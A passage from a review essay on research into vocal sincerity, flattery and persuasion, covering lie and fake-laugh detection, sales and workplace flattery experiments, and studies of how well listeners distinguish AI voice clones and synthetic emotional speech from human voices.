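How people interpret the pattern depends on what they think the speaker is doing. In another experiment, 20 people were told that the speakers had been answering questions of varying difficulty, and rated how certain they sounded. Seventeen used the pattern in the expected way, and nobody reversed it. Another 20 people were told that the speakers had been playing poker and might be bluffing, and rated how likely each speaker was to be lying. Eight thought the doubtful voices were lying, seven thought the confident voices were, and five showed no clear preference. The seven apparently reasoned that a bluffer would try to sound confident.

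This is good evidence that listeners infer motives, and it is hard to reconcile with any simple list of vocal cues. Some listeners took a confident tone as a sign of honesty, while others took the same tone as a sign of bluffing. The recordings can't show which group was right, because no one in them was telling the truth or lying.

### Persuasion that listeners notice

Van Zant and Berger (2019), in *How the Voice Persuades*, tested whether putting on a confident voice persuades listeners. They asked 24 people to read the same positive review of a television aloud twice, once normally and once to persuade a listener to buy it. The readers could win a gift card if they succeeded. As far as anyone knew, they had no opinion of the television, so their enthusiasm was much like that of a sales assistant on commission.

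Each of 713 listeners then heard one recording. Those who heard a persuasive reading liked the television slightly more (5.17 versus 5.01 on a seven-point scale). Some listeners had first read a notice that the manufacturer had paid the reviewer. The notice made them like the television less, but it did not measurably weaken the effect of the voice. In a second experiment, some speakers said they wanted to convince the listener to buy the television. This admission also made the pitch less effective overall, but the persuasive voice still helped.

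A third experiment tested whether listeners noticed. This time the speakers wrote their own reviews of a short research task, and some were told to make the wording persuasive.

| | Obvious attempt to persuade (1–7) | Liking for the task (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voice | 4.18 | 4.51 |
| Persuasive voice | 4.56 | 4.86 |
| Ordinary wording | 4.16 | 4.73 |
| Persuasive wording | 4.57 | 4.65 |

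Listeners noticed the persuasive voice about as much as the persuasive wording, but only the voice swayed them. In a later experiment, listeners had to choose a task to do. After hearing a persuasive voice, 81% chose the one the speaker recommended, compared with 76% after an ordinary voice.

The persuasive voices were louder and varied more in volume, which made the speakers seem more confident. Van Zant and Berger argue that listeners took this confidence as a sign that the speaker really liked the product, and did not find the speaker less sincere. Speakers also raised their pitch when they tried to persuade, but pitch had no effect on listeners' attitudes.

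These effects are small, and participants who were never going to buy the television had little reason to be on guard. The researchers also never varied confidence on its own, so the evidence for its role rests on correlations between ratings. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that spotting a tactic protects people from it. Persuasion knowledge seems to work better against words than against tone, perhaps because people think speakers can't easily control their tone.

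People can control the impression their voice gives quite well, at least for a sentence or two. *Human talkers change their voices to elicit specific trait percepts* reports an experiment in which speakers tried to convey particular traits. When they tried to sound likeable, listeners found them more likeable than when they tried for anything else. Speakers had more trouble conveying intelligence and confidence, which listeners tended to confuse.

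Since then, research on vocal sincerity has mostly studied speakers. For *Speaker differences in volitional voice modulation*, Guldner, Nees and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 24 people who were trying to sound likeable, hostile or intelligent, and linked differences in their vocal control to empathy. If more empathetic people are better at sounding likeable on purpose, a likeable voice could be quite good evidence that a speaker is kind but poor evidence that she means a particular compliment.

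### Laughs and cries

Laughter is easier to study than praise because a researcher can make someone laugh for real. It may also be hard to fake convincingly, because spontaneous laughter seems to come from an old vocal system that humans share with other mammals, while deliberate laughter uses the newer system that produces speech. If the speech system can't fully imitate the older one, a fake laugh should sound a little off to anyone, whatever language they speak.

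In *The Perception of Spontaneous and Volitional Laughter Across 21 Societies*, Bryant, Fessler and colleagues (2018) played 36 laughs by young American women to 884 people, from students in large cities to Shuar villagers in Ecuador, and asked whether each laugh was real or fake. Half the laughs came from conversations between friends, and half from women responding to the instruction "now laugh". Listeners were right 64% of the time overall. The averages for the 21 societies ranged from 56% to 69%, all better than chance.

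Societies differed in bias as well as accuracy. People in small-scale societies were more inclined to call a laugh fake, while people in industrialized ones were more inclined to call it real. So the truth bias seen in lie detection may not be equally strong everywhere, at least for laughter.

The fake laughs in this experiment were probably easier to spot than the ones people meet at work. Bryant and colleagues acknowledge that laughing on command is not much like laughing at a boss's joke, when the situation makes it easier to laugh convincingly. Deliberate laughs are also often not deceptive, as when people laugh briefly to show that they have got the point or that it is someone else's turn to speak.

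Crying is harder to study, because inducing it is unpleasant and doesn't always work. Pinheiro, Anikin and colleagues (2021), in *Emotional authenticity modulates affective and social trait inferences from voices*, used both laughs and cries from six speakers. The speakers produced real laughs by watching videos they found funny, and real cries by thinking about upsetting events in their lives, sometimes pretending to cry until the crying became real. Then 137 listeners, most of them young women, rated each sound on several nine-point scales.

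Listeners rated real laughs about two points more authentic than acted ones, and real cries 1.4 points more authentic. To measure accuracy, the researchers counted a rating as correct if it fell on the right side of the scale's midpoint. By this measure, listeners correctly judged 66% of the real laughs and 62% of the acted ones. They correctly judged 73% of the acted cries but only 42% of the real ones.

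If "acted" is the thing to detect, these percentages give a d′ of about 0.7 for laughs and 0.4 for cries. Listeners showed almost no bias for laughs but clearly leaned toward "acted" for cries. However, the uncertainty around all four percentages is large, and the researchers could not establish that accuracy differed between laughs and cries. Some of the "real" cries may also have been partly fake, given how the speakers began them.

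Cosme and colleagues, who used recordings made in the same way, also measured the pupils of 28 listeners. Pupils widen with mental effort and emotional arousal. The listeners' pupils widened more for acted laughs than real ones, but more for real cries than acted ones. The researchers tentatively suggest that a fake laugh takes more effort to work out and a real cry is more upsetting. If so, listeners react to the difference between real and acted sounds as well as rating it, but pupil size alone can't show whether effort or arousal caused the reaction.

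Listeners' judgments of the speaker may matter more for manipulation. In the experiment by Pinheiro and colleagues, ratings of authenticity and trustworthiness correlated at 0.83, probably in part because the same person gave both ratings to the same sound within a few seconds. But listeners also rated speakers as more trustworthy when the laugh or cry was spontaneous, by 1.4 points for laughs and 1.0 for cries. The same six people made all the sounds, so the spontaneous ones did not come from more trustworthy people, and a dishonest person who is really amused could also sound more trustworthy.

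*Behind a Voice There is a Speaker*, a review of research on vocal emotion, describes experiments in which people learned to recognize voices and heard good or bad stories about the speakers. The stories affected how trustworthy the voices sounded afterwards.

### Smiles

Psychologists also call the felt smile in the nurse experiment, which creases the skin around the eyes, a Duchenne smile. People respond to it much as they do to a spontaneous laugh. According to a 2016 meta-analysis by Sarah Gunnery and Mollie Ruben, people rate Duchenne smiles, and those who produce them, more positively than other smiles. Pinheiro and colleagues cite research in which people with Duchenne smiles also seemed more trustworthy.

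But when Eva Krumhuber and Antony Manstead asked people to pose such a smile in 2009, many could. A salesperson may need only a little practice to do the same. Creased eyes are therefore effective at making someone seem sincere, but they are a much less reliable sign that the person is.

### The cues side by side

Very few of these results connect a vocal cue to what a speaker really felt. Most connect it to what listeners believed.

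| Cue | Effect on listeners | Evidence about real feelings or lies |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Faster compliments sound more sincere (Fish and colleagues), and faster words sound more certain (Goupil and colleagues) | Lies are slower than truths in several studies, but not in all |
| Pitch level | A higher start sounds more sincere in compliments, and higher laughs sound more real | Pitch tends to rise in lies, and real laughs are higher than acted ones |
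| Change in pitch | A falling pitch sounds certain and honest | Not established for compliments |
| Loudness | A loud start sounds honest, a loud main phrase sounds insincere, and louder, more varied speech sounds confident (Van Zant and Berger) | Results for lies conflict |
| Voicing | Laughs with less voicing sound more authentic (Pinheiro and colleagues) | Real laughs have more breathy, unvoiced gaps between the voiced parts (Bryant and colleagues) |

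Pitch can mislead listeners because strong feeling raises it, whether the feeling is amusement or the fear of getting caught. A listener who took a high voice as a sign of lying would misjudge a lot of laughter. Loudness is also hard to interpret, because its effect seems to depend on where in the sentence it comes.

### Bad judges or weak cues

Listeners judge about 64% of laughs correctly. Their average accuracy in lie detection is 54%, according to Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis. Neither figure is impressive, perhaps because people ignore good cues or because there is not much to hear.

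Psychologists often separate these with the lens model, named after an idea of Egon Brunswik's that people see the world through a lens of imperfect cues. In a simplified form, it says that

accuracy = R<sub>e</sub> × G × R<sub>s</sub>

Accuracy here is the correlation between a listener's judgments and the truth. R<sub>e</sub> is how well the available cues predict the truth when combined in the best way. G is how closely the listener's method of combining them matches the best one, and R<sub>s</sub> is how consistently she applies her own method. Accuracy can be low because the listener judges badly (low G or R<sub>s</sub>) or because the cues are weak (low R<sub>e</sub>).

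For an unbiased listener hearing equal numbers of truths and lies, 54% correct is a correlation of only 0.08. An excellent judge and a poor one can both get this score. If R<sub>e</sub> is 0.10 and both G and R<sub>s</sub> are 0.9, accuracy is 0.10 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.08. This listener is an excellent judge, and perfect judgment would raise her score to only 55%. If R<sub>e</sub> is 0.5 and R<sub>s</sub> is 0.9, but G is only 0.18, accuracy is again about 0.08. This listener is using almost entirely the wrong cues, and better ones would help her a lot.

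In a 2011 meta-analysis, Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond examined whether people are poor at detecting lies because they rely on the wrong cues or because the cues are weak. They compared the behaviour that makes people seem deceptive with the behaviour that actually accompanies deception, and found considerable overlap. They concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and that accuracy is low mainly because the cues are weak.

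This is compatible with the finding that people hold false beliefs about liars, such as that they avoid eye contact, because what people say about their judgments is a poor guide to how they make them. When Goupil and colleagues asked listeners directly, the listeners tended to say that liars speak at a higher pitch, although average pitch had not affected judgments in the first experiment. They had no shared opinion on most other questions about the voice, even though they had just followed a common pattern when rating how certain the speakers sounded.

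The laughter experiment allows a more direct comparison, because the researchers knew which laughs were real and measured all of them. Their best acoustic model correctly classified 77% of the laughs it had not been trained on, relying mainly on the breathy gaps and on how tonal the sound was. A second model used only the features that predicted listeners' answers, such as pitch and variation in loudness. It got 64% right, the same as the listeners.

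So listeners seem to have got about as much as they could from the cues they used but missed some better ones, which partly explains their errors in judging laughter. The best model had a d′ (a measure of discriminability) of about 1.5, twice that of a typical listener. With only 36 laughs, however, the margins of error are wide enough that the true gap could be much smaller. The model also had the advantage of training on laughs labelled as real or fake, feedback that people seldom get.

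Listeners are also inconsistent. When Goupil and colleagues secretly repeated some pairs of voices, listeners gave the same answer about honesty only 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Many of those pairs differed only slightly and at random, so real speech may be easier to judge. But listeners who often judge the same recording differently can't be very accurate, even with good cues.

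It is still unclear how much sincere and insincere compliments differ in sound. Fish and colleagues showed that listeners can hear some difference, but they sorted their recordings by how sincere they sounded before measuring them. Sorting all 256 recordings by the attitude each speaker was supposed to have, then testing whether a model can tell the two groups apart in speakers it was not trained on, would show how large the difference is. The result would still apply only to actors. Better recordings might come from people who rate a stranger's poems in private and then have to say something nice about them to the poet.

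## Flattery experiments: motives, recipients and onlookers

A listener who can't tell from a speaker's voice whether a compliment is sincere can still consider who is praising whom and what the speaker might gain. Most flattery experiments test this kind of judgment without vocal cues. Participants read about a flatterer, watch one or buy something from one, while the researchers vary the flatterer's rank, the timing of the compliment or who receives it.

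### Nice to the boss

Vonk (1998), in *The slime effect*, reported five experiments on how people judge someone who is pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates. In the first two, participants judged such a person to be extremely dislikeable and slimy. In the third, pleasant behaviour toward a superior was enough to make participants suspect an ulterior motive, and seeing the same person be unpleasant to subordinates confirmed the suspicion.

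Some invented numbers help explain why behavior toward subordinates matters so much. Suppose one employee in five is slimy, and on a given day 95% of slimy employees are pleasant to the boss, as are 80% of the others. Someone who sees an employee being pleasant to the boss should raise her estimate of the chance that he is slimy only from 20% to about 23%. Suppose also that 60% of slimy employees are rude to an intern that day, against 10% of the others. If she then sees him being rude to the intern, her estimate should rise to 64%. Almost everyone has a reason to be nice to the boss, but an intern has little to offer, so people treat interns more or less however they like.

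In the fourth experiment, participants also saw the slimy pattern where it didn't exist, wrongly judging that a person had been more likeable toward superiors (an illusory correlation). Vonk took this as evidence that people have a ready-made idea of the slimy employee and fit what they see to it. In the fifth experiment, participants picked out the pattern without prompting, however much time they had to think. Onlookers therefore seem to recognize flattery of superiors quickly, but they sometimes see it where there is none.

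### Before and after the sale

Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, argued that whether shoppers think of a salesperson's motive depends on how easily the motive comes to mind and how much attention they have to spare. A customer who is trying on a jacket, talking to the assistant and working out whether she can afford it has less attention to spare than a bystander.

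The timing of a compliment can make its motive more or less obvious. A salesperson who praises a jacket before the customer decides whether to buy it has a plain reason to do so, but the reason is harder to see once the customer has paid. Campbell and Kirmani found that when the motive was obvious, busy customers and unoccupied bystanders both took it into account. When it was less obvious, the customers were less likely than the bystanders to think of it, and they rated the salesperson as more sincere.

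Real shoppers can be more suspicious than this suggests. *Christmas Clerks Beware* (Chan, 2006) describes an experiment that Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke ran with 102 students at a sunglasses kiosk. The clerk complimented some customers before they bought a pair and others afterwards, saying that the sunglasses were great, looked good on them and really suited them. The clerk chatted with a third group without complimenting them. Customers who had received compliments trusted the clerk less, even if the compliments came after the sale and could no longer influence it.

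The researchers call this the sinister attribution error, because the customers assumed a bad motive when the situation gave them little reason to. In signal detection terms, this is a false alarm. In Ray (2007), *Suspicious minds*, Darke attributes the error to a flood of advertising and sales pitches that has made distrust the default. This seems to contradict truth-default theory, although Levine could reply that a sales counter itself triggers suspicion. In a 2003 survey that Chan cites, only 10% of consumers had any trust in sales agents, compared with 33% for car mechanics.

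People judge flattery a little better when they only imagine shopping. *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* (Main, 2005), the thesis behind this work, includes a study with written scenarios. Participants correctly allowed for the ulterior motive when the flattery came before the purchase, but were still too negative about flattery that came after it. Customers in a real shopping situation were even less likely to distinguish between the two.

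In another field experiment, the clerk gave a negative evaluation before the flattery, and customers responded only slightly more positively. By the likelihood-ratio argument, the improvement should have been large, because a clerk who is willing to say that something looks bad evidently doesn't praise everything.

It isn't clear that the shoppers at the kiosk were wrong, though. A clerk may want a customer to come back or keep the sunglasses. The clerks were also following a script, so their compliments carried no information about how the sunglasses looked, and shoppers lost nothing by ignoring them. If the shoppers made a mistake, it was thinking worse of the clerk.

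The kiosk result is compatible with Campbell and Kirmani's because the two studies made different comparisons. Campbell and Kirmani compared customers with bystanders, while Main and her colleagues compared customers who heard flattery with customers who didn't. A customer can be less suspicious than a bystander and still trust a flattering clerk less than a merely chatty one. But the distrust at the kiosk may not be typical of all shops. In *Captatio Benevolentiae*, Cavazza and Guidetti cite studies in which customers were more likely to trust a salesperson who complimented them, and to do what she wanted.

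### Recipients and onlookers

People seem to be worse at spotting flattery when they are its target. According to Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, onlookers easily recognize a lower-ranking person flattering a higher-ranking one, because the flatterer's dependence alerts them, but the target often doesn't notice. Jones thought neither party had much reason to look closely. The target is happy with the praise, the flatterer may not realize he is being insincere, and both come away feeling that they get on well.

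Vonk's 2002 paper, *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*, attributes the gap between how recipients and onlookers judge flatterers to recipients' wish to think well of themselves. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, draw on it to argue that recipients judge flatterers kindly because they want to believe the praise. The praise does not make onlookers feel better about themselves, so they are more likely to suspect a cynical motive.

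The recipient also has an innocent explanation for the compliment. If a customer believes she has good taste, she can explain a sales assistant's praise as a statement of fact, without reference to the commission. A bystander who sees nothing special about her taste needs the commission to explain the praise. They could be reasoning equally well from different opinions of the customer.

In *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, Gordon (1996) pooled earlier research and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on performance ratings and a larger one on how much people liked the ingratiator. The size of the effect depended partly on how transparent the ingratiation was and whether the person judging was its target or an onlooker.

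*Political Skills which Increase Income*, a blog post summarizing Gordon's analysis of 69 studies, gives some of the figures as Cohen's d (not the d′ of signal detection), which is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. The effect was 0.31 for flattery, 0.23 for agreeing with the target's opinions and 0.05 for doing favours. If ratings follow a normal curve, a d of 0.31 means that about 62% of flattered people rate the flatterer above the average rating given by people who weren't flattered.

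Flattery generally still worked on people who saw through it, though less well. Outside the laboratory, however, the average effect of ingratiation was negative. The post's author adds in the discussion below it that the difference between laboratory and field was no longer significant once Gordon controlled for transparency. Flattery may do worse at work because colleagues see through it more often than strangers in a laboratory do.

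*Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) is a more recent meta-analysis that allows a comparison of recipients and onlookers. It covers impression management, meaning anything people do to control the impression they make, honest or not. In some interview studies the interviewer rated the candidate, and in others an onlooker did. The figures below are correlations between the candidate's use of tactics and the rating, corrected for measurement error, with 95% confidence intervals.

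| Tactics | Interviewer rates | Observer rates |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.35) | 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.29) |
| Other-focused, such as flattery and agreement | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.33) | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.13) |
| Self-focused, such as self-promotion | 0.30 (0.21 to 0.40) | 0.13 (−0.19 to 0.46) |

Peck and Levashina explain the gap much as Campbell and Kirmani would. An interviewer has to ask questions, follow the answers and form a judgment all at once, so she has trouble separating a candidate's charm from his qualifications. Vonk attributes the gap to the recipient's vanity. The last row of the table is weak evidence against vanity, because a candidate's boasting doesn't raise the interviewer's self-esteem, yet the gap is at least as wide. But the observer figures are very uncertain, and vanity could still matter for flattery in particular. Researchers could test the two explanations by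 distracting the onlookers, who should then rate a flatterer about as kindly as his target does if attention explains the gap, but stay sceptical if vanity does.

In two experiments by Cavazza and Guidetti, onlookers weren't especially suspicious of flattery. In the first, 63 students read a campaign speech by a fictitious candidate for a student post. In some versions he said he had always valued the students of the department he was visiting, which was either the reader's own or the philosophy department. Readers liked him best when he praised their own department, but they didn't find him more manipulative or hypocritical when he praised the philosophy department. In the second experiment, a politician addressed either students or farmers, and student readers rated him higher when he flattered his audience, whichever group it was.

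Cavazza and Guidetti's explanation is that someone who says kind things about others seems kind. Readers may also have had little to be alarmed about, because the flattery was a single polite sentence to a crowd.

In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta studied how people react when they see someone else receive a compliment that appears sincere. HKUST (2016), the Hong Kong university where Sengupta did this research, gives the example of a salesperson telling another customer that she has fantastic fashion sense. If the customer has already paid, an onlooker may think well of the salesperson on reflection. But the onlooker's spontaneous reaction is less friendly, because she compares herself with the other customer and feels envious. The envy may even lead her to do what the flatterer wants.

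These studies don't establish that onlookers are better judges of sincerity than recipients. They compare how favourably people rate flatterers, and onlookers' lower ratings could come from general suspicion (a different criterion) or from envy. To test whether the two groups differ in how well they tell sincere compliments from insincere ones (discriminability), researchers would need to ask both to judge some compliments that the speakers privately meant and some that they didn't.

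### Flattery that nobody believes

In an earlier paper, *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested flattery with an obvious motive. Participants read a leaflet for a new department store that complimented their sense of style, which the store could not have known anything about. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly recognized the leaflet as flattery meant to sell them something.

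Chan and Sengupta distinguish two attitudes a reader might have toward the store. Her explicit attitude is the considered opinion she states after discounting the flattery. Her implicit attitude is an automatic reaction to the pleasure of the compliment. To measure the implicit attitude, the researchers gave some participants only five seconds to answer each question, on the theory that correcting for an ulterior motive takes longer. Other participants had unlimited time. HKUST reports that the hurried group rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably.

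The automatic attitude also predicted how likely people later said they were to shop at the store and join its club better than their considered opinion did. According to HKUST, researchers in one study collected instant and considered answers from 55 students and asked them about the store again three days later.

In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back three days later to choose.

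Bad news about the store had a similarly uneven effect. Reading that it had high prices or a limited range of clothes lowered participants' considered opinion of it, but not their automatic attitude.

Chan and Sengupta also tested whether the effect comes from a wish to feel good about oneself. Before seeing the leaflet, some participants wrote about a trait they valued in themselves, and others about something they would like to change. The flattery had less effect on the automatic attitudes of people who had written about a good trait, and more on those of people who had criticized themselves. This fits Vonk's explanation of why recipients are so receptive.

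The five-second limit is a crude way to measure an automatic attitude. Participants were still giving their opinion of the store, only faster, and people might rate anything more generously when hurried. The writing tasks partly answer this objection, because ratings that reflected only haste would be unlikely to depend on whether participants had just written about their own good points or bad ones.

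However, the coupon result could arise without people holding two attitudes. After three days, they may remember that a store left a pleasant impression but forget why they dismissed it. Persuasion researchers have long called such delayed effects sleeper effects. A shop could benefit in the same way under either explanation.

The experiments support each other, but they come from one pair of researchers and mostly concern an imaginary store. Independent replication would be especially useful for the coupon result. If that experiment had about as many participants as the one with 55 students, the difference between 54% and 80% would be barely statistically significant, and the real difference could be much smaller.

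### Praise for powerful people

A boss who gets a compliment from an employee faces Jones's dilemma from the other side, since she knows the employee depends on her. In *Poisoned Praise*, Kunstman, Fitzpatrick and Smith (2018) tested whether this makes powerful people discount praise. They told students they would work with a partner as boss, subordinate or equal. Bosses believed they would evaluate their partner and divide up raffle money and research credits. Each student then wrote about how their personality resembled a cheetah, an elephant or a monkey, and got glowing comments from the partner, who was really a computer program.

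The researchers asked the students what had influenced the comments. Bosses gave more weight than subordinates and equals did to outside reasons, such as the partner wanting the boss to like her, relative to their own creativity or personality. Role explained about 13% of the variation in these answers among the 121 students analyzed. Bosses also saw more bad traits in their partners, such as being fake, than subordinates did, but the evidence for this is weaker because the overall effect of role on these ratings was not statistically significant (p = .077).

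A second experiment included neutral comments as well as praise. Bosses tended to discount both, so power seems to make people dismiss others' opinions in general rather than make them good at detecting flattery. But discounting was associated with a worse opinion of the partner only when the comments were positive. A boss could therefore think less of an employee for expressing sincere admiration.

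A flatterer can avoid this suspicion by coming to mean the flattery. The British Psychological Society describes research by James Westphal and Guy Shani on company directors who were about to meet someone with a say in board appointments elsewhere. Directors who talked themselves into liking the other person beforehand were more convincing. Their warmth was at least partly sincere, even though they had cultivated it to get a board seat.

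Leaders who reward flattery may lose the respect of onlookers. Rogers and colleagues examined this in seven main studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in all. In the first, according to PsyPost, 181 academics read about a PhD student who flattered a senior professor at a conference and asked for a favour. They thought the professor more naive and less competent if he granted the favour than if he refused. The student flattered him in both versions, so this comparison alone can't rule out that granting the favour would have lowered their opinion of him even without the flattery. Across the studies, onlookers also doubted the leader's organization and how fairly it treated people.

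Leaders whom the onlookers didn't know well were a partial exception, because granting the favour could make them seem warmer. One researcher described an experiment with a similar result in Fortune (2016). Participants played newcomers to a job and watched a supervisor with an employee. When the supervisor spoke warmly of the employee, calling him a "good guy", the newcomers liked the supervisor, and it made almost no difference whether the employee had used flattery. Newcomers may accept friendliness as sincere because they have little other information.

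### Noticing and resisting

Onlookers who see a leader reward a flatterer tend to conclude that the leader didn't recognise the flatterer's motive. But Rogers and colleagues point out that the leader may have understood it and granted the favour anyway. People can notice flattery without resisting it, much as listeners in Van Zant and Berger's experiments noticed the persuasive voice and still liked the product more.

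*Sincere praise and flattery* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants received sincere praise or flattery from a face on a screen. They recognized the flattery as flattery and thought it less reliable than the sincere praise. But it made them happier than a control condition did, and they liked the flattering face more than the control face. Participants who tended to seek praise more had a weaker preference for the sincere face over the flattering one (r = −0.42). That correlation comes from only about 30 people, so its size is uncertain.

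Noticing a flatterer's ulterior motive might not stop the flattery from working, for several reasons. A compliment can be true even if the speaker has a bad reason for giving it. A customer may think that a shop assistant is only trying to sell her a jacket, and also that she does look good in it. She may feel that she owes the assistant something for being nice, or she may remember the compliment next week and forget that the assistant was on commission.

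The benefit of noticing flattery more often depends on how people react when they notice it. Suppose flattery raises liking for the flatterer by 0.4 standard deviations if the recipient doesn't notice it and by 0.2 if she does. If people notice a quarter of the flattery they receive, the average gain is 0.35. Training them to notice three quarters of it would reduce the gain only to 0.25, so the flatterer would keep more than two thirds of the benefit. If noticing cancelled the effect, the same training would cut the gain from 0.30 to 0.10. And if people reacted like the customers at the sunglasses kiosk, noticing flattery would make them trust the flatterer less.

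*Beyond Skepticism* reports four studies in which drawing on persuasion knowledge could make people find a message more credible, rather than making them more sceptical. This is reasonable if they recognize that honest sellers also use the tactic.

In the leaflet experiments, flattery had less effect when participants wrote about a trait they valued in themselves. The task gave them no information about the store or its motives, so it is unlikely to have made them better at noticing flattery. It probably just reduced their need for a compliment.

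## Experiments with synthetic voices: whether the vocal cues carry over

When someone tells a friend that her bikini "looks really beautiful," listeners judge the compliment's sincerity partly by its speed and pitch. They may judge a talking chatbot's compliments in the same way. How far this misleads them depends on whether they can tell that the voice is synthetic, and on whether synthetic speech contains the cues that make people sound sincere.

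### Telling a clone from a person

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, copied the voices of 220 people with the commercial service ElevenLabs, using only two recordings of each. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning AI. When a real voice was paired with its clone, listeners answered "same" about 80% of the time. The typical listener gave that answer for only 11% of the pairs in which two different people had similar voices, so listeners weren't answering "same" to everything.

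Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, which gives a d′ (discriminability) of about 0.7. Listeners in the experiment by Pinheiro and colleagues did about as well at telling real laughs from acted ones.

A listener's impression that a voice is artificial is weak evidence that it is. These listeners called 60.8% of the clones artificial, but also 32.6% of the real voices, so a clone was only about 1.9 times as likely as a real voice to be called artificial. If one caller in a hundred were a clone, the impression that a caller sounded artificial would raise the probability that the caller was a clone from 1% to just under 2%.

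The clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners did better with longer ones. The listeners also didn't know the speakers. Someone who gets a call from a clone of her sister's voice knows the real voice much better than they did, but she probably isn't listening for a fake. If she takes the voice for her sister's, it doesn't need to sound especially warm, because she already believes her sister cares about her.

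*Voice deep fakes sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), a study co-led by the psychologist Nadine Lavan, compared human voices with clones and with voices that a model generated without copying anyone. The clones could sound as real as the human voices. Some earlier research found that people judge AI-generated faces to be human more often than real faces, but Lavan and her colleagues found no such effect for voices. Listeners rated both kinds of synthetic voice as more dominant than human voices, and some synthetic voices as more trustworthy.

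In Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, Lavan says that making the voice clones took a few minutes of recordings, minimal expertise and almost no money. The headline overstates the study, which found only that listeners have difficulty telling cloned voices from real ones.

In *Attractive synthetic voices*, Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri (2025) found that their 75 listeners often mistook synthetic voices for human ones, even though the researchers had generated them back in December 2022. The listeners still found the synthetic voices less attractive overall. They preferred happy-sounding voices to sad or angry ones, whether human or synthetic.

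Listeners did worst in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on phone scams. Twenty-two Americans heard 16 scam-call openings, half human recordings and half synthetic, and answered "AI", "human" or "unsure". Only 37.5% of their answers were correct, and their d′, a measure of how well they could tell the two apart, was close to zero. By contrast, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* that people classified voices significantly better than chance.

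### Why the results differ

Some of these results are compatible, because listeners who do "significantly better than chance" almost certainly have some ability, but it may be small. The evidence that Barrington and colleagues' listeners could detect clones is overwhelming, yet they missed about four in ten of them.

The quality of the synthetic voices matters too. Barrington and colleagues cite earlier studies in which listeners were right 70% to 80% of the time, but those studies used less advanced systems, and such scores may not apply to the voices people hear even a year later.

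The phone-scam result needs more caution because Bhatti and colleagues counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. Someone who guessed on some clips and answered "unsure" on others would therefore score below 50%. Their clip-by-clip results imply that between 42% and 47% of the other answers were correct, which is still poor but closer to the 50% expected from guessing than 37.5% is.

The experiment also used only two synthetic voices, Michael and Matt, and two human speakers, with four clips from each. The table shows how many of these clips listeners most often took for human or for AI.

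| Voice | Mostly taken for human | Mostly taken for AI | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael (synthetic) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Matt (synthetic) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Human speaker 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Human speaker 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Michael, a synthetic voice, and speaker 1, a human, read the same scripts, so the wording can't explain why listeners mistook Michael for a person and speaker 1 for software. Perhaps Michael sounded very natural and speaker 1 rather stiff. For the other two voices, the most common answer was right for half the clips. A different pair of voices might have produced a quite different score, and recruiting more listeners would not have made the result less dependent on the choice of voices.

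The listeners' explanations may be more informative than their scores. Many took an "um", a pause or a stumble as a sign of a human speaker, and suspected voices that sounded too smooth or too flat. But Bhatti and colleagues had written the same filler words and pauses into the scripts for people and software, so a scripted "um" was equally likely to come from either. It may even have made the human speakers sound less natural, since a scripted "um" is hard to read aloud convincingly.

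Listeners who feel sure don't seem to be much more accurate, either. The phone-scam listeners were often fairly confident about clips that most of them got wrong. Ivory and colleagues found that people's confidence tracked their accuracy for faces but not for voices.

### Emotion in synthetic speech

A listener who knows that a voice is synthetic may still react to its tone. In *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, Fan and Liu (2025) tested how well synthetic voices convey emotion. They recorded two trained speakers saying 20 Mandarin sentences with neutral content, such as "The package will arrive today", in five tones: happy, sad, angry, fearful and neutral. They then generated the same sentences and tones with the speech system Seed-TTS. In their first study, 38 listeners chose which of the five tones they heard in each clip and rated how natural it sounded.

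| | Synthetic | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all emotions | 72.65% | 79.82% |
| Correct, sadness | 69.85% | 81.87% |
| Correct, fear | 61.08% | 69.47% |
| Naturalness (1–7) | about 4.0 | about 5.5 |

Listeners could usually recognize the emotion in a synthetic voice, whereas guessing would have been right 20% of the time. They did nearly as well with synthetic anger and happiness as with the human versions. The gap was largest for sadness, which could be a handicap for a system meant to sound sympathetic.

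Listeners can recognize an emotion without believing it is real, as they might with an overacted sob. The human speakers in this study were also acting, so the study compared two kinds of imitation and didn't test whether listeners could tell a real feeling from a synthetic one.

The more natural clips tended to have more jitter and shimmer, tiny irregularities in the pitch and loudness of a voice, with strong correlations of about 0.73 and 0.76. Fan and Liu suggest that a little roughness makes a voice sound real. However, if the human recordings had more roughness and sounded more natural for other reasons, the same correlations could appear even if listeners ignored it. Adding jitter and shimmer to otherwise identical synthetic clips would show whether they make a voice sound more natural.

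### Voices that sound trustworthy by default

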